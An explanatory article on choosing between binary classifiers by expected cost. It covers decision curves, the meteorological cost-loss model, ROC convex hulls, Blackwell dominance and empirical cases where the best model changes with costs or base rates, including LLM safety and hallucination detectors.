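Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that net benefit equals π − (expected cost)/C_P. When the costs and the base rate π are fixed, the policy with the lowest expected cost therefore also has the highest net benefit. A decision curve, which plots net benefit against t*, extends the comparison to users with different costs.

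### The weather forecasters' version

Meteorologists usually do this calculation with the cost-loss model. A user can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Stephenson names papers by Allan Murphy from 1966 and 1977 as early studies of it. In *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, Richardson (2000) applied it to the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

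Protecting costs C whether or not the weather turns bad. A false alarm therefore costs C, and a miss costs L − C, because a user who had acted would have avoided the loss L but still paid C for protection. With C_N = C and C_P = L − C, the action threshold t* is C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep at $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The ratio of the two costs is 0.1, so the boy should call whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. Even if he judges the odds perfectly, up to 90% of his calls could be false alarms.

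To compare users with different costs, meteorologists use relative value, the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one. They measure both savings from the cheaper default. Perfect forecasts have an expected cost of zero in our notation, so

relative value = 1 − (expected cost of the classifier)/(expected cost of the cheaper default)

When the base rate is below t*, the cheaper default is flagging nothing, at πC_P. Substituting the cost formula gives

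relative value = TPR − m·FPR

When the base rate is above t*, the cheaper default is flagging everything, at (1 − π)C_N, which gives

relative value = (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR)/m

As the base rate rises, m falls. Relative value rises while the first formula applies, peaks at m = 1, where π = t*, and then falls under the second formula. At the peak, both formulas give TPR − FPR. The first formula reaches zero at m = TPR/FPR and the second at m = (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), so the classifier is useful only between these two values of m.

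With C_P/C_N = 50, relative value peaks at a base rate just under 2% for both A and B. At that base rate, A achieves 49% of the possible saving and B achieves 80%. Peirce's 0.523 for Finley is also the relative value of Finley's forecasts to a user who thinks a missed tornado is 54 times as bad as a false alarm.

Richardson explains the peak intuitively in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*. When the two defaults cost the same, knowing how common the event is doesn't help the user decide, so a forecast can help most. When protection is very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, one default is already nearly as good as a perfect forecast, and even occasional errors can cancel the small remaining saving.

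### Why some users gain and others lose

Every classifier that does better than guessing is useful to some users. Its TPR is higher than its FPR, so TPR/FPR is above 1 and (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) is below 1. A user whose m is 1 therefore always gains from it. But m depends on each user's costs and cases, and it may fall outside the useful range. If the classifier is only slightly better than guessing, that range is very narrow.

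Richardson evaluated ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day over the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the saving possible with perfect forecasts, but users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. ECMWF advises users for whom a forecast has negative value to return to the default policy.

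Real users may well be among those who lose out. Richardson collects published cost-loss ratios that are all below 0.2: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. These users care about different kinds of weather, so the limits for rain don't apply to them directly, but their low ratios suggest that a forecast tuned for a middling ratio would not suit many of its users.

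Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men who have raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten of the men has a high-grade cancer, and the test has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.10. This means that 31% of the men who test positive have a high-grade cancer, compared with 6.9% of those who test negative. The test is therefore worth using only if the lowest probability of high-grade cancer that would justify a biopsy is between those two figures.

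For a man who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Using the test on 100 men like him, instead of giving all of them a biopsy, avoids 81 unnecessary biopsies and misses six cancers. The six misses do as much harm as 54 unnecessary biopsies, so using the test is better by the equivalent of 27 unnecessary biopsies. For a man who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk, a missed cancer is 19 times as bad, and the same six misses do as much harm as 114 unnecessary biopsies. That is more than the 81 the test avoids, so he should have the biopsy without the test.

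Probability forecasts help with this problem because they let each user choose a threshold. Richardson found that a user of ECMWF's six-day temperature forecasts for Europe with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 could get 40% of the possible saving by acting when the forecast probability was at least 10%, but would gain nothing by waiting until it reached 50%.

Rousson and Zumbrunn saw a similar pattern in a model of deaths from coronary heart disease, fitted to 4,658 people of whom 30% died of it within 30 years. When they set the threshold to each user's own t*, the model beat both defaults for t* from about 0.15 to 0.5. When they instead fixed the threshold at 0.306, which maximizes TPR − FPR, the model's net benefit fell below that of one of the defaults once t* moved a little away from 0.306.

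Choosing the right threshold works only if the predicted probabilities are roughly accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk of prostate cancer by ten. The AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs. Using the model could then be worse than having no model.

The alternative may also be an existing selection rule instead of a default. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* compares several models with the entry criteria of a large screening trial. The models do better if missing a detectable cancer is between 5 and 999 times as bad as screening someone unnecessarily. That range covers most plausible ratios, but the comparison doesn't show that screening by either method is better than screening nobody.

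### The cost of running the classifier

So far the classifier itself has been free. The overhead of running it doesn't affect the choice of threshold, but it matters here because the default policies don't incur it. If running the classifier costs K per case, it is worth using only if

πC_P·TPR − (1 − π)C_N·FPR > K

and

(1 − π)C_N(1 − FPR) − πC_P(1 − TPR) > K

The left sides are the savings over flagging nothing and over flagging everything. Both must now exceed K instead of zero, so the useful range narrows at both ends.

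Suppose that running either classifier on a case costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, so K = 0.1. The range of base rates at which A is worth running shrinks from 0.04%–3.8% to 0.44%–3.4%, and B's shrinks from 0.22%–15.3% to 0.44%–13.6%. A's lower limit rises elevenfold because its main advantage at low base rates was raising so few false alarms, and a cost on every case is like adding false alarms. With K = 0.5, A isn't worth running at any base rate, because it saves at most 0.48 per case over the better default. B is still worth running at base rates between 1.3% and 6.8%.

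In medicine, running a classifier may require a risky or unpleasant procedure, and that harm can be hard to quantify. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients you would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. One divided by that number is the "test harm", which they subtract from net benefit. In our notation it is K/C_P. With K = 0.1 and C_P = 50, the answer is 500 patients and the test harm is 0.002. Before test harm is subtracted, a perfect classifier has a net benefit equal to the base rate, so even it would not be worth running at base rates below 0.2%.

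## Why can two classifiers swap places?

When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, A and B both beat the default policies at base rates between 0.22% and 3.8%, but which one is better changes within that range. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 50, A's errors total 8,497 per 100,000 cases at a base rate of 0.3%, and B's total 11,470. At 1%, the totals are 25,990 for A and 14,900 for B.

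### The indifference condition

A and B cost the same when the line joining them has the required slope:

(TPR_B − TPR_A) / (FPR_B − FPR_A) = m

The left side depends only on the classifiers, and the right side only on the costs and the base rate. For A and B, the left side is 0.40/0.09 = 4.44. If m is higher than that, B's extra catches aren't worth its extra false alarms, so A is better. If m is lower, B is better.

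Two classifiers can swap places only if each is better on one kind of error. If one has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR, the left side is negative and cannot equal m, which is never negative.

With C_P/C_N = 50, the condition puts the switch between A and B at a base rate of 0.09/(0.09 + 50 × 0.40), or 0.45%. With a base rate of 1%, it puts the switch at a cost ratio of 99 × 0.09/0.40, or about 22, which is also the number of extra false alarms that B raises for each extra catch. The other two switches, from flagging nothing to A at m = 50 and from B to flagging everything at m = 0.11, come from the limits of usefulness in the previous section.

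| Required slope m | Cheapest policy | Base rate, if C_P/C_N = 50 | C_P/C_N, if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 50 | flag nothing | below 0.04% | below 2 |
| 4.44 to 50 | A | 0.04% to 0.45% | 2 to 22 |
| 0.11 to 4.44 | B | 0.45% to 15.3% | 22 to 891 |
| below 0.11 | flag everything | above 15.3% | above 891 |

A clinic moves down this table if more of its patients have the disease, or if its doctors decide that a missed case is worse than they had thought.

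Here are the totals per 100,000 cases just below and just above the switch from A to B, with costs counted in false alarms and C_P/C_N = 50.

| | A at 0.4% | B at 0.4% | A at 0.5% | B at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives missed | 200 | 40 | 250 | 50 |
| False alarms | 996 | 9,960 | 995 | 9,950 |
| Total cost | 10,996 | 11,960 | 13,495 | 12,450 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the cases are negative at both base rates. But there are 100 more positives at 0.5%. A misses 50 of them, adding 2,500 to its cost, while B misses 10, adding 500.

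This close to the switch, the wrong choice adds less than 10% to the cost. Further away the penalty is larger. A costs 74% more than B at a base rate of 1%, and B costs three times as much as A at 0.1%. Drummond and Holte, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000), warn against judging such gaps by the distance between two points on the ROC graph. The difference in cost is the difference in TPR weighted by πC_P, minus the difference in FPR weighted by (1 − π)C_N. The same two points can therefore have nearly equal costs for one user and very different costs for another.

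### The ROC convex hull

Comparing every pair among dozens of classifiers would be tedious, so Provost and Fawcett find every classifier that could be the best choice at once. They plot every operating point, including the two default policies, and draw the ROC convex hull, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Only the points at its corners need to be kept.

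You can build the hull by hand by starting at (0, 0) and drawing the steepest line to another point. You then do the same from that point, considering only points to its right, until you reach (1, 1). Suppose a third classifier, D, has an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.65. From (0, 0), the slope is 50 to A, 13 to D and 9 to B, so the first corner is A. From A, the slope is 3.75 to D and 4.44 to B, so the next corner is B, and the hull passes above D.

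D is never the best of the three classifiers, even though it catches more positives than A and raises fewer false alarms than B. It beats A only if m is below 3.75 and beats B only if m is above 5, and no value of m satisfies both conditions.

The same is true of any point below the hull. The hull point directly above it has the same FPR and a higher TPR, and therefore a lower expected cost. That hull point lies on a straight segment between two corners. Expected cost changes at a constant rate along the segment, so at least one of the corners has an expected cost no higher than the hull point's.

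A new classifier matters only if it lies above the existing hull. One with an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.75 would lie above it. The hull's slope would then be 8.33 from A to the new classifier and 2.5 from the new classifier to B. With C_P/C_N = 50, the new classifier would be the best choice at base rates from 0.24% to 0.79%, replacing A in the lower part of that range and B in the upper part.

A single model's thresholds also have a hull. In the ten-case example, only three of the eleven thresholds are ever the best: 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. One way to remove the others is to pool neighbouring scores. This means merging a higher-scoring group with the group just below it whenever the higher group has a smaller share of positives, and repeating until the shares never rise as the scores fall. The ten cases then form four groups, with positive shares of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The ROC curve of scores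 pooled in this way is the hull of the original curve (*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, 2026).

### Mixing two classifiers

Randomly mixing two classifiers can also achieve the points between their corners. Suppose we randomly send each case to B with probability q and to A otherwise. The combination has an FPR of 0.01 + 0.09q and a TPR of 0.50 + 0.40q. As q goes from 0 to 1, it moves along the straight line from A to B.

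A user who only wants the lowest expected cost doesn't need to mix classifiers, because one end of the line is always at least as good as the middle. Mixing helps when there is a separate limit, such as a bank's requirement that the FPR not exceed 0.05. B exceeds that limit and A is below it. Sending 44% of cases to B and the rest to A gives an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for D at the same FPR. The drawback is that two identical customers may get different decisions.

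In *Realisable Classifiers* (1998), Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved that such mixtures work and tested them on real data. For one test, they built two models of thyroid disease, each using a single measurement, and the models' ROC curves crossed. They drew the hull over both curves using 1,700 patients and applied the mixtures to 1,700 others. The results followed the predicted hull. The same happened in a satellite-image task with five sets of measurements, none of which was best at every setting.

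### Where the switch comes for whole curves

When both classifiers have adjustable thresholds, the fair comparison is between the best point on one curve and the best point on the other, because the user will not run both classifiers at the same FPR. The point where the curves cross is therefore the wrong place to switch from one classifier to the other.

Suppose two classifiers, F and G, have simple ROC curves. F's curve, TPR = √FPR, rises steeply at first. G's curve, TPR = 2·FPR − FPR², is below F's until they cross at an FPR of 0.38 and a TPR of 0.62, and above it after that. The table gives the best point on each curve for three values of m, with the cost at that point as a fraction of the cost of flagging nothing.

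| m | F's best (FPR, TPR) | G's best (FPR, TPR) | F's cost | G's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (0.17, 0.42) | (0.40, 0.64) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | (0.25, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | (0.31, 0.56) | (0.55, 0.80) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Two classifiers swap places when m equals the slope of the line that touches both their curves. For F and G this happens at m = 1, because a line of slope 1 touches F's curve at (0.25, 0.50) and G's at (0.50, 0.75). Drummond and Holte describe finding this common tangent by rolling an iso-performance line around the two hulls until it touches both. A and B have one point each, so their common tangent is the line that joins those points.

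Both classifiers perform equally well where their curves cross, but Drummond and Holte observe that this performance is never the best available, whatever the costs or class frequencies. For any m between 0.81 and 1.24, each curve is the higher of the two at its own best point, so someone who compares the curves at F's best point will choose F, and someone who compares them at G's will choose G.

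The crossings do show how many switches there are. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* cites a result that the ROC curves of calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves, which plot expected loss against the action threshold. F and G cross once, so they swap places once.

### When the ranking never changes

If one classifier's hull lies on or above the other's at every FPR, no change in costs or base rates can reverse their ranking. For every point on the lower hull, the higher hull has a point with the same FPR and at least as high a TPR, so the expected cost at its best point is no greater.

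The converse is also true. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives a pair of formulas, due to Torgersen, that convert an ROC curve into the lowest risk at every base rate and back again. In our notation, with k(m) as the height of the best iso-performance line, they are

k(m) = the maximum over all FPRs of (TPR − m·FPR)

TPR = the minimum over all m of (k(m) + m·FPR)

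If one classifier's expected cost is no higher than another's at every m, its k(m) is at least as high at every m. By the second formula, its hull is then nowhere below the other's. So if the hulls cross, each classifier has the lower expected cost at some values of m, though the user's own m may be far from any value where they swap places.

The hulls matter here, not the raw operating points. Neither A nor B beats D on both kinds of error, but someone who has both A and B never needs D.

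### Blackwell's theorem

So far the user has had two options, to flag a case or to pass it. The statistician David Blackwell studied the more general question of when one source of information is better than another for every decision that might be based on it. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of actions and losses, it can achieve any expected losses that the other can. A classifier's score is an experiment in this sense because it gives evidence about whether a case is positive or negative.

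Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, for problems with two states, whether one classifier dominates another depends only on their two error rates. Goela and Raginsky (2018) put the result geometrically in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*. One classifier dominates another exactly when its region of achievable points, including random mixtures, contains the other's region. The hull is the upper edge of that region, and reversing every answer gives the lower edge. A classifier with the higher hull is therefore at least as good for every decision-maker, whatever their costs and base rate.

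This also covers decisions with more than two options, because they break down into yes-or-no decisions. Börgers (2023) proves this for any finite number of actions in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*. Suppose a bank can approve a payment, phone the customer or block the card. These cost 50, 10 and 0 if the payment is fraudulent, and 0, 1 and 5 if it is honest. Phoning instead of approving saves 40 if the payment is fraudulent and costs 1 if it is honest, so it is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 1/41, or 2.4%. Blocking instead of phoning saves a further 10 if the payment is fraudulent and costs a further 4 if it is honest, so it is worthwhile above 4/14, or 29%. The bank's total saving, compared with approving every payment, is the sum of the savings from these two decisions. A classifier that is at least as good as another at every cost ratio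 is therefore at least as good for both decisions, and so for the whole problem.

Another equivalent condition is that you could imitate the worse classifier by adding noise to the better one. Suppose A and B are two thresholds on one model's scores, and together they divide cases into high, middle and low scores. Half the positives and 1% of the negatives score high, and 40% of the positives and 9% of the negatives score in the middle. Flagging a random 94% of the high scores and 45% of the middle ones gives an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.65, the same as D's. D's flags therefore contain no information about a case's class that the model's scores lack.

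For classifiers with a single operating point, Blackwell's test amounts to comparing the ranges of m in which each beats the default policies. One classifier dominates another if its range contains the other's. A's range is 0.505 to 50 and B's is 0.111 to 9, so neither dominates. A does dominate a classifier with an FPR of 0.50 and a TPR of 0.70, whose range is 0.6 to 1.4. That classifier catches more positives than A, but any user who might want the extra catches would do better by using A or flagging everything.

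Dominance is hard to achieve because a small difference in TPR can break it, so knowing that neither classifier dominates doesn't tell you whether the choice between them matters much. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) compares a graded test, whose curve is TPR = 1.5·FPR − 0.5·FPR², with a yes-or-no test that has an FPR of 0.50. If the yes-or-no test has a TPR of 0.625, it lies exactly on the curve and the graded test dominates it. If its TPR is 0.63, the graded test no longer dominates, but the yes-or-no test is better only for users whose m is between 0.9 and 1.1, and it lowers their costs by less than 0.6%.

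More evidence about each case can also change the ranking of these two tests. Mu and colleagues show that the graded test dominates again after enough independent repetitions of each test on the same case.

Among classifiers that use the same data, one that ranks cases by their true likelihood ratio has the highest possible TPR at every FPR, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. So if two classifiers with the same inputs swap places, at least one of them must be ranking some cases in the wrong order. Two classifiers with different inputs can swap places even if each ranks cases as well as its inputs allow. For example, one blood test may be good at confirming a disease and another at ruling it out.

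### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the use

The developer can measure a model's ROC curve on a given population without knowing who will use the model. The user has to supply m, which depends on how the model will be used, so two users with different values of m may be right to choose different models from the same graph.

The right threshold also depends on how the classifier will be used. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that two classifiers can have identical curves but different accuracies, because accuracy also depends on each one's threshold. A dominant model with a badly chosen threshold can perform worse than a weaker model with a good one.

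Blackwell's guarantee also requires that all positives carry the same costs, and likewise all negatives. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) states explicitly that the payoff may depend on which of the two hypotheses is true, but not on the particular state within it. Suppose two fraud detectors have the same FPR and face 90 small frauds and 10 large ones. The first catches all the small frauds and none of the large ones, while the second catches 70 small frauds and all 10 large ones. The first has the higher TPR, 0.90 against 0.80, but if a large fraud costs ten times as much as a small one, the second prevents nearly twice the loss.

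The population matters for a similar reason. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* notes that a classifier can dominate on a whole population but do worse on some subgroups. A children's hospital choosing between two models therefore needs each model's curve for children, even if one model dominates among patients of all ages.

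## How often does the best model change in real comparisons?

The ranking of two classifiers can change whenever their hulls cross. To see how often this happens, Provost and Fawcett examined two 1990s comparisons of learning algorithms. They checked each dataset for a dominant algorithm, one whose ROC curve was the highest throughout.

### Sixteen datasets from the 1990s

Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area under the ROC Curve*, compared two decision trees, two neural networks and two statistical methods on six medical datasets. The tasks included predicting diabetes, telling malignant breast tumours from benign ones, and predicting which heart patients would bleed heavily after surgery. He used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine. Bradley was studying the AUC, not dominance, but he published the ROC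 curves, and Provost and Fawcett found no dominant algorithm on any of the six datasets.

Some of those crossings may be noise, since the datasets had only 113 to 768 cases. In the smallest, the bleeding dataset, about 28 of the 113 patients bled heavily, so correctly classifying one more of them raises the TPR by about 3.5 percentage points. With so few cases, two equally good algorithms would usually produce curves that cross.

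Dominance is also hard to achieve with six algorithms, because the winner has to beat five rivals everywhere. If the leading algorithm had a 70% chance of dominating each rival, independently of the others, it would dominate all five only about 17% of the time.

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, used ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine-learning research. Each had at least 250 cases, and decision trees were less than 95% accurate on all of them. The algorithms were:

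- a single decision tree;
- bagged trees, which combine many trees trained on random resamples of the data;
- naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by a vote of the most similar training cases.

Only one of the ten datasets, Vehicle, had a dominant algorithm, bagged trees. Provost and Fawcett describe two others, Adult and Waveform-21, as very close to having one. Very few of the 100 separate test runs, ten per dataset, had a dominant algorithm. But each run used only a tenth of the data for testing, so the ROC curves should cross by chance even more often there.

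For four of these datasets, Provost and Fawcett list the best algorithm at each required slope. Solving the definition of m for the base rate turns those slopes into base rates:

π = 1 / (1 + m·C_P/C_N)

On the Road dataset, where the positive class is grass, the best model changes once, at m = 0.38, with naive Bayes best below that value and bagged trees best above it. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the change happens at a base rate of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and naive Bayes is better when positives are more common than that. If the two errors are equally bad, it happens at 72%.

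Satimage, a dataset of satellite images, has six switches.

| Required slope m | Best algorithm | Base rate, if C_P/C_N = 50 | Base rate, if C_P/C_N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 31.14 | bagged trees | below 0.06% | below 3% |
| 7.54 to 31.14 | 3 nearest neighbours | 0.06% to 0.26% | 3% to 12% |
| 3.11 to 7.54 | 5 nearest neighbours | 0.26% to 0.64% | 12% to 24% |
| 2.60 to 3.11 | 3 nearest neighbours | 0.64% to 0.76% | 24% to 28% |
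| 0.22 to 2.60 | 5 nearest neighbours | 0.76% to 8.3% | 28% to 82% |
| 0.05 to 0.22 | bagged trees | 8.3% to 29% | 82% to 95% |
| below 0.05 | naive Bayes | above 29% | above 95% |

Three of the six switches are between using three neighbours and using five, which are two settings of the same algorithm. A user would probably lose little by keeping either one. If we count them as one algorithm, it is the best choice at base rates from 3% to 82% when both kinds of error cost the same. At the extremes of the table, the best setting may be to flag nothing or everything, and then the choice of algorithm makes no difference.

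### Language models with and without reasoning

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models detect unsafe text and hallucinations. Here, a hallucination is an answer that the documents supplied with the question don't support. Each model classified every text twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The score was the probability that the model gave to the positive label.

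One of the safety detectors was a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training for the task. Reasoning raised its average accuracy over nine datasets from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when Chegini and colleagues set the threshold for an FPR of 1%, reasoning cut its TPR (which they call recall) from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table compares it with QwQ-32B, a model designed to reason, on six hallucination datasets.

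| | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 15% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, direct | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% | – |
| Safety, with reasoning | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% | – |
| Hallucinations, direct | 81.4% | 0.889 | 51.8% | 61.6% | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| Hallucinations, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.921 | 39.2% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 84.8% |

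The safety result may not be a real swap. The accuracy figures use a threshold of 50%, at which the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of the safe texts. The direct version had the higher AUC, and it had the higher average TPR at every FPR that Chegini and colleagues measured for this model, from 0.1% to 5%. With a better threshold, it might have had the higher accuracy too. However, the curves could still cross at an FPR above 5%.

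The hallucination result is a clearer swap. The direct version is ahead at an FPR of 1% and the reasoning version from 3% upwards. The line between those two measured points has a slope of (0.620 − 0.518)/0.02 = 5.1, so among the measured points, a user with a higher m should prefer the direct version. This means a base rate below 16% with equal error costs, or below 0.4% with C_P/C_N = 50. These limits are rough, because each TPR is an average over datasets that each had their own threshold, and a detector in use would probably have only one.

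Chegini and colleagues trace the loss at low FPRs to errors in which the models are nearly certain of the wrong label. They stopped the models partway through reasoning and measured the probability of the positive label at each step. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at first to 99% by the end. The average over many false alarms rose similarly.

The problem is that some harmless texts score as high as the unsafe ones. Extreme scores alone would not matter, since only the order of the scores affects the curve. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold above nearly all the harmless texts, and most of the unsafe texts then fall below it too. On HarmBench, one of the safety datasets, the Llama detector with reasoning caught 89.0% of the unsafe responses at the 50% threshold, with an FPR of 44.1%. At an FPR of 1%, it caught none, while the direct version caught 21.2%.

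Reasoning can help even at low FPRs. On CovidQA, a hallucination dataset, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinations at an FPR of 1% with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning version's low FPR on this dataset, which was only 2.4% even at the 50% threshold. The other two reasoning models they tested also did much better with reasoning on CovidQA. But Lynx-8B, which was trained specifically to detect hallucinations, did worse, catching 57.4% with reasoning and 68.8% without it.

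Averaging the two versions' scores raised QwQ-32B's TPR on CovidQA to 79.2%, higher than either version alone. In safety detection at an FPR of 1%, averaging beat both versions for only three of five general-purpose models, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did worse than the direct version for the other two.

The scoring method can also change which version does better. When Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 in the safety task, the reasoning version had a higher TPR at an FPR of 1% (15.5% against 10.0%). When they used the probability of the label with the same prompts, the direct version had a higher TPR (30.6% against 16.8%). Stated confidences take only a few values, so many texts tie. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the top score, keeping the FPR at or below 1% requires flagging nothing.

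Averages also hide differences between datasets. Chegini and colleagues report results for three reasoning models on each of the fifteen datasets, which gives 45 comparisons of a model with and without reasoning. The version without reasoning was ahead at every measured FPR in 26 comparisons, and the reasoning version in 6. In the other 13 (29%), which version was ahead depended on the FPR. Some of the leads were tiny, and the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same datasets. There may also be crossings at unmeasured FPRs, since the highest measured was 5% for safety and 15% for hallucinations.

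### Two models built by coding agents

The best model can also change with the number of cases a team has time to review. The two models mentioned earlier from *Identical Runs, Different Results* predict whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The one with the lower AUC finds more late flights when the team reviews 5,000 of its million cases, but fewer when it reviews larger numbers of flights.

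| Cases reviewed | Caught by the model with AUC 0.7695 | Caught by the model with AUC 0.7471 | Precision of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | 11.2%, 12.1% |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | 6.8%, 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | 3.7%, 3.5% |

The example assumes a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100, so the action threshold t* is 10/110, or 9.1%. Both models' precision is above this threshold at 5,000 reviews and below it at the two larger volumes. Compared with reviewing nothing, 5,000 reviews would save the team about $11,800 with the higher-AUC model and $16,300 with the other, while 20,000 reviews would lose it about $51,000 and $58,000 respectively. The higher-AUC model is therefore better only at volumes where, given these costs, the team should review nothing. The most profitable volume is probably below 20,000, but the three rows don't show exactly what it is or which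 model is better there.

Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka, who ran the comparison, call it "Illustrative, not a forecast". They selected and scored both models on the same test data, in which half the flights were late, and assumed that only the base rate would differ when the models were used. They chose the two models from 52 runs of a single coding agent, one because it scored best and the other because it scored near the median. A single pair chosen as an illustration can't show how often such reversals happen.

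### Detectors that won at every measured point

In some recent comparisons, one model wins throughout. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares a specialised classifier for hazardous genetic sequences with two of Anthropic's general-purpose language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It turns the language models' answers into flags in two ways, so each of them has two operating points.

| Language model and reading | FPR | TPR of the language model | TPR of the specialised classifier at that FPR |
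|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, reading A | 0% | 2.4% | 22.9% |
| Opus 4.8, reading A | 1.5% | 28.1% | 92.1% |
| Opus 4.8, reading B | 8.0% | 83.0% | 98.8% |
| Sonnet 5, reading B | 37.6% | 83.2% | 99.8% |

Four points are enough to show dominance here because the language models have no other settings in this comparison.

The test had only 362 negative cases, so the evidence is weaker than the gaps suggest. At an FPR of 1%, about four negatives score above the threshold, and the specialised classifier's TPR is 72%. Allowing five raises its TPR to 92%. The comparison at an FPR of 37.6% is the most precise because it is based on 136 negatives, but almost any good classifier would catch nearly all the positives at such a high FPR. The third row is probably the most useful. There, 29 negatives score above the threshold, and the specialised classifier misses 1.2% of the positives while Opus misses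 17%.

Detectors of AI-written text are harder to judge because many comparisons emphasize the AUC. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the Binoculars detector has the highest AUC of the seven detectors in all six conditions, which include both clean text and text that has been partly replaced. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 0.1 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. Even a large lead in AUC doesn't prove that one ROC curve is above another everywhere.

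The difference matters most at low FPRs. *ARB* (2026), another benchmark for these detectors, uses the TPR at an FPR of 1% as its main measure, because a false alarm can mean falsely accusing a writer. According to the paper, a detector can have a respectable AUC and still catch almost nothing at that FPR.

The best detector on one set of texts may also lose on another. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained detectors by two methods, and the standard method did slightly better on their own test set. On student essays from a different source, the best detector from the standard method flagged 91.41% of the human essays and 85.72% of the AI-written ones, which is worse than guessing. The best detector from the other method flagged 0.66% of the human essays and 84.16% of the AI-written ones. No change in costs could make the first detector worth using for those essays. The reversal came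 from the change of essays, so it isn't evidence that the two methods' curves cross on any one set of texts.

### Why there is no overall rate

These results measure different things, so combining them into a single percentage would be misleading. The 1990s comparisons tested several algorithms on each dataset, and one algorithm dominated all the others in only one of sixteen datasets. The comparisons of language models with and without reasoning had only two contenders, and one of them led at every measured point in 32 of 45 cases. Reversals look almost universal in the first group and like a minority in the second, but they may have been no more frequent between pairs of the older algorithms than between the language models.

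None of these researchers sampled their datasets or models at random. Bradley chose medical data in which the two classes overlap, and Provost and colleagues left out datasets that were easy for decision trees. Researchers who find a reversal also have more reason to publish results at several operating points. But many comparisons report only an AUC or a single threshold, so any reversals in them go unnoticed. It isn't clear which of these biases is larger.

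Reversals are still common enough, in both old and recent models, to make it unwise to assume that the model with the best headline score is also best at a particular m. Checking this takes more data than many of these studies had, especially for users who need a low FPR. Measuring an FPR of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 10,000 negative cases.

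## What do accuracy, AUC and other single scores assume about costs?

Most comparisons of classifiers rank the models by a single score, such as accuracy or AUC, without mentioning costs. But choosing between models usually means accepting more of one error to reduce the other, so any score that ranks them implies a rate of exchange between the two errors, even if nobody chose it. For some scores that rate is a single value of m, while others average over many values.

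### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. The share it gets wrong is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, which is the expected cost when C_P and C_N are both 1. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore right if you consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) prove in *LxCIM* that any score that is calculated from the four outcome counts and ignores which class the errors came from carries the same information as accuracy.

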